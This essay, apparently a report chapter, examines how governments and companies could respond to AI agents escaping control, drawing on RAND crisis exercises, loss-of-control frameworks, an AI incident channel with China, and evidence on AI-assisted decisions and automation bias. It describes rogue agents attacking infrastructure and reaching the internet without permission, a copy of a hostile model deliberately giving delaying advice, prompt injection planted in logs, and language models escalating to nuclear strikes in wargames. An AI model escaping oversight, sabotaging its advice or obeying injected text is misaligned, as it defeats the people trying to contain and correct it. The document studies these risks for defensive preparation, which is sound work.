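RAND, an American research organisation, has been running exercises called Day After AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In each exercise, 10 to 16 participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They have two hours to discuss a two-stage scenario, without preparing beforehand.

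*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, the Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The runs had 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest mostly policy analysts. In the first stage, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, participants learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are now spreading around the world and taking over factories, and they don't communicate with anyone.

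In the first stage, participants disagreed mainly because they suspected different attackers.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to deter China elsewhere, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| Rogue AI agents | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

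The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so participants wanted to know who was responsible before committing, and asked for a faster way to find out. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack and that a government could start during the investigation, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

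Attribution was slow after the Hugging Face attack too, because OpenAI and Hugging Face did not compare their evidence until four days after the attack became public. They might have done so sooner if they had already agreed whom to call and what to share.

Participants often found that they lacked the means to act. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems, but doubted that the government knew which ones those were or could switch them off. They also wanted a detailed response plan, backups for essential services and, in one run, communications that the agents could not have compromised. A playbook instruction to disconnect the water plants saves no time if the plants have no manual controls.

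The participants also disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might need to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed. It would be better to have this argument before a crisis.

Smith and colleagues do not report how long decisions took, so the exercise can't show how much time a plan would save. The game also skips some of the hardest waiting, because participants are told at the start of the second stage that AI agents are responsible and don't have to find that out. RAND intends to give participants ready-made playbooks in some later runs and ask for criticism. It could also copy the surgical trial by giving playbooks to a random half of the groups, timing every group's decisions and having outside experts judge them.

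### What to prepare for

Somani and colleagues, also at RAND, focus on what happens once an AI system starts to escape control. They want governments and developers to agree on what counts as loss of control and which signs should trigger an alert. Companies would write rules for passing warnings upwards, test those rules in regular exercises, and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. Governments would consider requiring incident reports. But Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if the system gains control of many resources before anyone notices.

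Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put more weight on limiting what a system can do in the first place. They advise looking at where people use it, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent that schedules hospital appointments, for example, doesn't need to be able to change prescriptions. They also distinguish three degrees of loss of control by how much harm it causes and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage but can still be contained, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction, so a response plan can only help before it happens. These distinctions could keep officials from treating every fault as a catastrophe and losing the public's trust.

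The RAND proposals mainly shorten the response, while Apollo's limits could give people longer to respond or leave the system with less to misuse. The events of 2026 suggest that both are necessary. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission, so a written limit was not enough. An agreed rule for escalating alerts might have saved weeks, since staff did not act on the June alert.

An earlier proposal from Wasil and colleagues is meant for worried employees who don't know whom to tell. They suggest a government hotline staffed by AI specialists, regular interviews with employees at AI companies, and inspectors based inside the companies, like those at American nuclear plants. The proposal is one of the few preparations aimed directly at shortening acceptance time, because an inspector who already knows the system needs less convincing than an official who has never heard of it.

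### A line between Washington and Beijing

In all four runs of RAND's exercise, participants wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI agent. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. By early October, neither government had reported using the channel in a real incident.

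The usual model is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take many hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship. Without that message, Soviet leaders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

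A communication channel between governments saves time only if the other side answers. In February 2023, shortly after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The same could happen in an AI crisis, especially while each government suspects the other of the attack. A government may also hesitate to report an escaped AI system if the report would reveal what its companies can build or how badly they protect it.

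Using the line regularly would help more than announcing it. The two governments could test it every month, agree on which incidents they must report, and rehearse a case in which neither knows whose agents are responsible.

### Which preparations would help against something new?

A plan saves time if it fits the crisis and can waste time if it doesn't. If it has a probability p of fitting, saves S hours when it fits and wastes W hours when it doesn't, then on average

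time saved = p × S − (1 − p) × W

Suppose a detailed plan for one kind of AI attack has a 20% chance of fitting the next crisis. It saves 20 hours if it fits, but otherwise people spend 10 hours on it before giving up, so on average it loses 4 hours. Now suppose an up-to-date contact list and a tested way to disconnect servers have a 90% chance of being useful. They save only 6 hours when they are useful, but they waste just an hour otherwise, for an average saving of 5.3 hours.

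The most useful preparations for a threat nobody has seen before are therefore likely to be the ones that depend least on predicting the threat correctly, such as South Korea's method for identifying an unknown disease and RAND's no-regret measures. Detailed plans are still worth writing for likely cases, provided people also practise recognising when a plan doesn't fit. That practice would reduce W, the time they waste on a plan that doesn't fit.

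Planning is harder against an intelligent opponent than against a virus, because the opponent might read the plan. AI agents might find a company's playbook on its servers, avoid showing the warning signs it lists and disable the phones it relies on. The company should keep some copies offline, have a second way to reach everyone and rehearse what to do if the agents already know the plan.

In the example of the runaway agents, a contract signed months earlier could have settled the 20-hour argument over compensation. The response would then have taken 58 hours instead of 78, well within the 72-hour window, without cutting the 10 hours of safety checks. If technicians who had rehearsed the shutdown could finish it in 8 hours instead of 12, the total would fall to 54. But the company would still need 36 hours to notice the agents and believe the warning, so even this well-prepared response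 would fail if the window were 48 hours.

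## Can AI-drafted options speed up human decisions?

Plans help least in a crisis nobody prepared for, because people have to work out a response as time runs out. Decision-support software gathers evidence, drafts options or predicts consequences, but people still make the decision. It could give them some of the speed that makes a hostile AI coalition dangerous, but only for the parts of a decision that software can do.

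This is Amdahl's law again, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl described in 1967 for machines that divide work among several processors. If a share f of a process becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a government needs 14 days to choose and authorise a response, and AI makes gathering evidence and drafting options ten times faster.

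| Part of the decision | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Drafting options | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Consulting the people affected | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Bargaining | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Authorisation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 14.0 | 10.2 |

The first two parts take 30% of the time (f = 0.3), so doing them ten times faster (s = 10) makes the whole decision 1.37 times faster. If AI did both parts instantly, the decision would still take 9.8 days. Halving the bargaining time would save another 2.4 days, so a tool that helped people agree a little sooner could be worth more than one that made writing much faster.

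With AI, the work that people still do takes up 96% of the remaining time, which makes it tempting to remove them. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* quotes Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the US Transportation Department, as saying of some uses of AI agents that "your human will always be your limiting factor". His examples were low-risk tasks, such as requesting documents from trucking companies. In a crisis, the time people spend on a decision also gives them a chance to notice that the plan is wrong.

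### Faster drafts and consultations

The Transportation Department also wants AI to write regulations. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that its general counsel expected Google's Gemini to produce a draft rule in 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and told colleagues, "We want good enough." At a demonstration, a presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, but one employee recalled that the document shown seemed to lack the text of the rule. The speed and workload figures are all targets or claims, and nobody has published a measurement.

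If the department met the 30-day target, the White House would normally still have up to 90 days for its review, and the public would usually get about 60 days to comment. That makes 180 days before the department can start on the final version. If a draft used to take a year, the same stages would have taken 515 days, so faster drafting could save a lot of time on an ordinary rule. In an emergency, an agency with good cause can skip the comment period, and that kind of legal permission would save more days than a faster draft.

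The time agencies save by using AI can also be lost later. Former officials warn in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that courts may overturn actions agencies took with AI's help. An agency that loses in court may have to start again.

Reading public comments is a better use for AI, because people can compare its work with their own. In *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026), the Transportation Department's deputy secretary says that AI already helps the department digest tens of thousands of comments. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives figures for Consult, a government-built tool that sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry by theme. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts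 spent 22 hours checking the results.

The evaluation compared Consult's labels with those of two groups of human reviewers, using a measure called the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × matching labels / (the tool's labels + the reviewers' labels)

If the tool and the reviewers each assign ten labels and eight match, the score is 0.8. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. The government also said that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This second comparison favors Consult because it could match either group.

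It is less clear how closely people checked the labels. In an earlier test on a Scottish consultation, reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per response and left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of them, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a page from the government's AI incubator. At that pace, reviewers could check about 3,400 responses in 22 hours, or 7% of those in the water review. The experts must have worked much faster or checked only a sample. The review team did read the responses of selected stakeholders in detail.

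The whole consultation took much longer than the sorting. The call for evidence opened on 27 February 2025 and ran for eight weeks (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and the Independent Water Commission (2025) dated its final summary of the responses 21 July, 144 days after the opening. If sorting by hand had taken 60 days instead of three, the process would have taken 201 days, so Consult would have made the sorting 20 times faster but the whole process only 1.4 times faster. Similarly, in a smaller British trial, a tool for planning officers in Greater Cambridge cut the analysis of responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), but residents still need weeks to respond.

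The largest claim comes from the United Arab Emirates, whose cabinet said in April 2025 that AI would speed up lawmaking by up to 70%, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. If this means a law will take 70% less time, the steps that AI speeds up must account for at least 70% of the current time, even if AI makes them instant. That is more plausible in the UAE than in most democracies, because its national assembly is mainly advisory and there is less bargaining to do. But the system is still in development, according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi*. A January 2026 white paper also ranks coherent and clear laws above "faster law", according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*.

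### Battle plans in seconds

The US Air Force has timed people and software on the same tasks in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, in the summer of 2025, seven teams had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the tools produced about 400 times as many plans per minute.

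A general involved in the project said that some of the AI's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as a sensor that didn't suit the weather. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* says that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, because people under pressure also write bad plans. In the third experiment, people took about 19 minutes and only 48% of their plans were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

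The colonel who ran the third experiment listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' usual training and gave them about 20 pages of new material. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all of its data beforehand. None of the six companies' tools was ready for real operations. The 97% figure is also only for the tool that did best on the day, and a commander would have to choose a tool before knowing which would do best.

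Generating options is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning process. If all 13 took equally long and this one became 19 times faster, the whole process would speed up by about 8%. The Air Force could automate other steps too, but people would still have to check the results. If an expert needs two minutes to look for subtle errors in a plan, checking ten plans takes 20 minutes, longer than people took to write three. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. At two minutes each, checking either tool's output would take more than 200 hours. A commander would be better off with three very different options and a list of what each one assumes.

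The Air Force again reported faster decisions after another experiment in 2026 (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*).

There is less evidence on civilian emergencies. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,179 AI products for this work from 717 companies, but did not test how well they perform. Few of the products help several organisations coordinate, although the delays in the Hugging Face case and at Pearl Harbor arose largely between organisations. Most also need a constant internet connection, which a disaster can cut and a hostile AI coalition might attack. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) collected 40 possible uses from workshops and interviews with 49 participants. Officials who took part worried about accuracy, lost oversight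 and impaired human judgement. More than half of local emergency agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, so even a tool that only reduced paperwork could give them time to prepare.

### Help with agreement itself

The best-known attempt to speed up agreement is the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind that takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works with groups of about five people:

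1. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the one with the broadest support.
4. People criticise that statement, and the language model revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants who were offered a bonus for doing well, so the result does not show that the machine can beat a professional. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The researchers also found that the revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms, and they got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of about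 200 people from across the UK.

In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, ran a larger field trial, asking residents what the city should become over the next 25 years. Almost 8,000 people cast more than a million votes on one another's ideas within about a month, and Google's AI helped summarise the results. Residents agreed on far more than many had expected, but they were only listing ideas they liked and didn't have to give anything up.

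Crisis negotiators usually do have to give something up. In a war of attrition like the one Alesina and Drazen described, each side is waiting for the other to pay, so a better-worded statement would not help. A mediator might help if each side told it confidentially how much the delay was hurting, but each would have a reason to exaggerate how long it could wait. The Habermas Machine is therefore most promising where people disagree because they have misunderstood one another or haven't found the right words, and least promising in disputes like the 20-hour argument over compensation in the runaway-agents example.

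### Approving what the machine suggests

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had an aid that usually told them when an event needed a response. When the aid missed an event that their instruments showed, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments.

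Experience only partly protects people from trusting wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. They had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
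| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When a tool becomes more reliable, its remaining errors can become harder to catch. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for tools in images of cluttered luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An officer checking plans has a similar task when 97% of them are viable.

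People sometimes hardly check an AI's answers. In 2025 two employees of DOGE, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, gave ChatGPT descriptions of humanities grants and asked whether each one related to diversity programmes. According to Ascher's critical commentary, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026), DOGE adopted the answers wholesale and ended more than 1,400 grants. A federal court ruled in May 2026 that the cuts were unconstitutional. The government argued that ChatGPT had only provided context, but the court answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, the question and the criterion. Unlike the radiologists, the employees were looking for grants to cut and had little reason to doubt answers that suited them.

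### Who writes the menu?

Leaders who check every option carefully may still choose badly if the options are too similar. In 2025, staff at the US housing department saw a presentation on SweetREX, a DOGE tool that recommends whether to keep or delete each regulation. Lawyers and officials would still make the final decisions. But the instructions made deletion the default and asked staff who disagreed to write down their reasons, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. Whoever sets the default gains an advantage before any vote, as with the snapback of sanctions on Iran.

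According to the presentation, the tool would cut the time needed to review 100,000 public comments from 36 hours to 2.4. People would have to read each comment in about 1.3 seconds to finish in 36 hours, and a former Labor Department official called the presentation's assumptions "wildly incorrect". Nobody outside the department seems to know whether the tool led it to change any rule.

A slanted assistant can also change what its users think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI writing assistant set to favour one answer. Those people were more likely to argue for that answer and to agree with it in a survey afterwards.

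In a military crisis, the danger is that AI will offer mostly aggressive options. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models control invented countries in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones also escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the 21 games, and no model chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much further in games with a deadline.

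Twenty-one games is a small sample, and developers have since released newer models. A model that plays a leader in a game may also behave differently from one that advises a real president. The effect of the deadline is still worrying, because people are most likely to ask AI for options when they are short of time.

The Cuban Missile Crisis suggests how much harm a narrow set of options could have done. If Kennedy's advisers had asked software on the first day for the best way to destroy the missiles, it could have produced ten detailed strike plans within a minute, but none would have been a blockade. Leaders could instead ask every tool for at least one reversible option and one that lets the other side back down.

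### An adviser with the opponent's faults

Using AI advice against a hostile AI coalition carries a further risk because the adviser may be very similar to the opponent. If a company asked another copy of the model behind the Hugging Face attack how to contain the agents, the copy might make the same mistakes they did, such as their wrong belief about the scoring. A copy that shared their goals might deliberately give bad advice. For example, it could recommend another day of investigation, which would sound careful but give the agents more time.

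An honest adviser can also be misled if the opponent can write text that it reads. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in a document, a weakness known as prompt injection. Runaway agents could leave instructions in the company's logs for any AI system to describe the traffic as a billing fault. The company could reduce this risk by using an adviser that has no access to the affected network and giving it copies of logs that the agents could not have edited.

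### Safeguards and the time they take

Asking a second AI model to review a plan can catch flaws that the first one missed. If each model overlooks a serious flaw in 10% of plans and their errors are independent, both will overlook it in only 1%. If the second model misses half of the flaws that the first one misses, the figure is 5%. The true figure may well be closer to 5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Using models from different developers is better than using copies of one model, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The check takes minutes, plus the time people need to look into any disagreement.

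People also rely less on bad advice if they have to think first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose a substitute for an ingredient in a meal, helped by suggestions from a simulated AI system. Some participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion, some had to request it and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. All three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion at once with an explanation, but they liked these designs less. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy hard thinking. Officials in a hurry would probably try to turn these features off.

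The evidence for required dissent is older. In an experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), groups of business students with a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to criticise the proposal, made better recommendations on a strategic problem than groups that sought consensus. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to accept them, which matters when the same people have to carry out the plan. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues later found that a person who really disagrees stimulates more original thinking than one who plays a role. A leader should therefore look for somebody who sincerely dislikes the plan before assigning a devil's advocate.

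Reviewers need protected time, and the organisation needs to know whether they are using it well. It can test this by planting known errors in the drafts, much as airport security services insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. If reviewers catch eight of ten planted errors, they are probably missing about a fifth of the real ones too, provided the planted errors are equally hard to spot.

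If AI cut the 10 hours of hospital checks in the runaway-agents example to two, the whole response would take 70 hours instead of 78.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Officials write down their own view first | Automation bias | 15 minutes |
| A model from another developer checks the options | Faults in a single model | 15 minutes |
| A critic argues against the preferred option | A narrow menu | 45 minutes |
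| Nobody may approve the plan during a fixed reading period | Hurried approval | 30 minutes |

Together these take an hour and three quarters, less than a quarter of the eight hours that AI saved, and the shutdown would still finish 15 minutes before the deadline. With so little time to spare, someone will probably suggest skipping the critic. The company could make that harder by agreeing beforehand that the shutdown order needs the critic's signature. The critic would sign to confirm that the officials have heard the objections, not to approve the order, so this would not create another veto.
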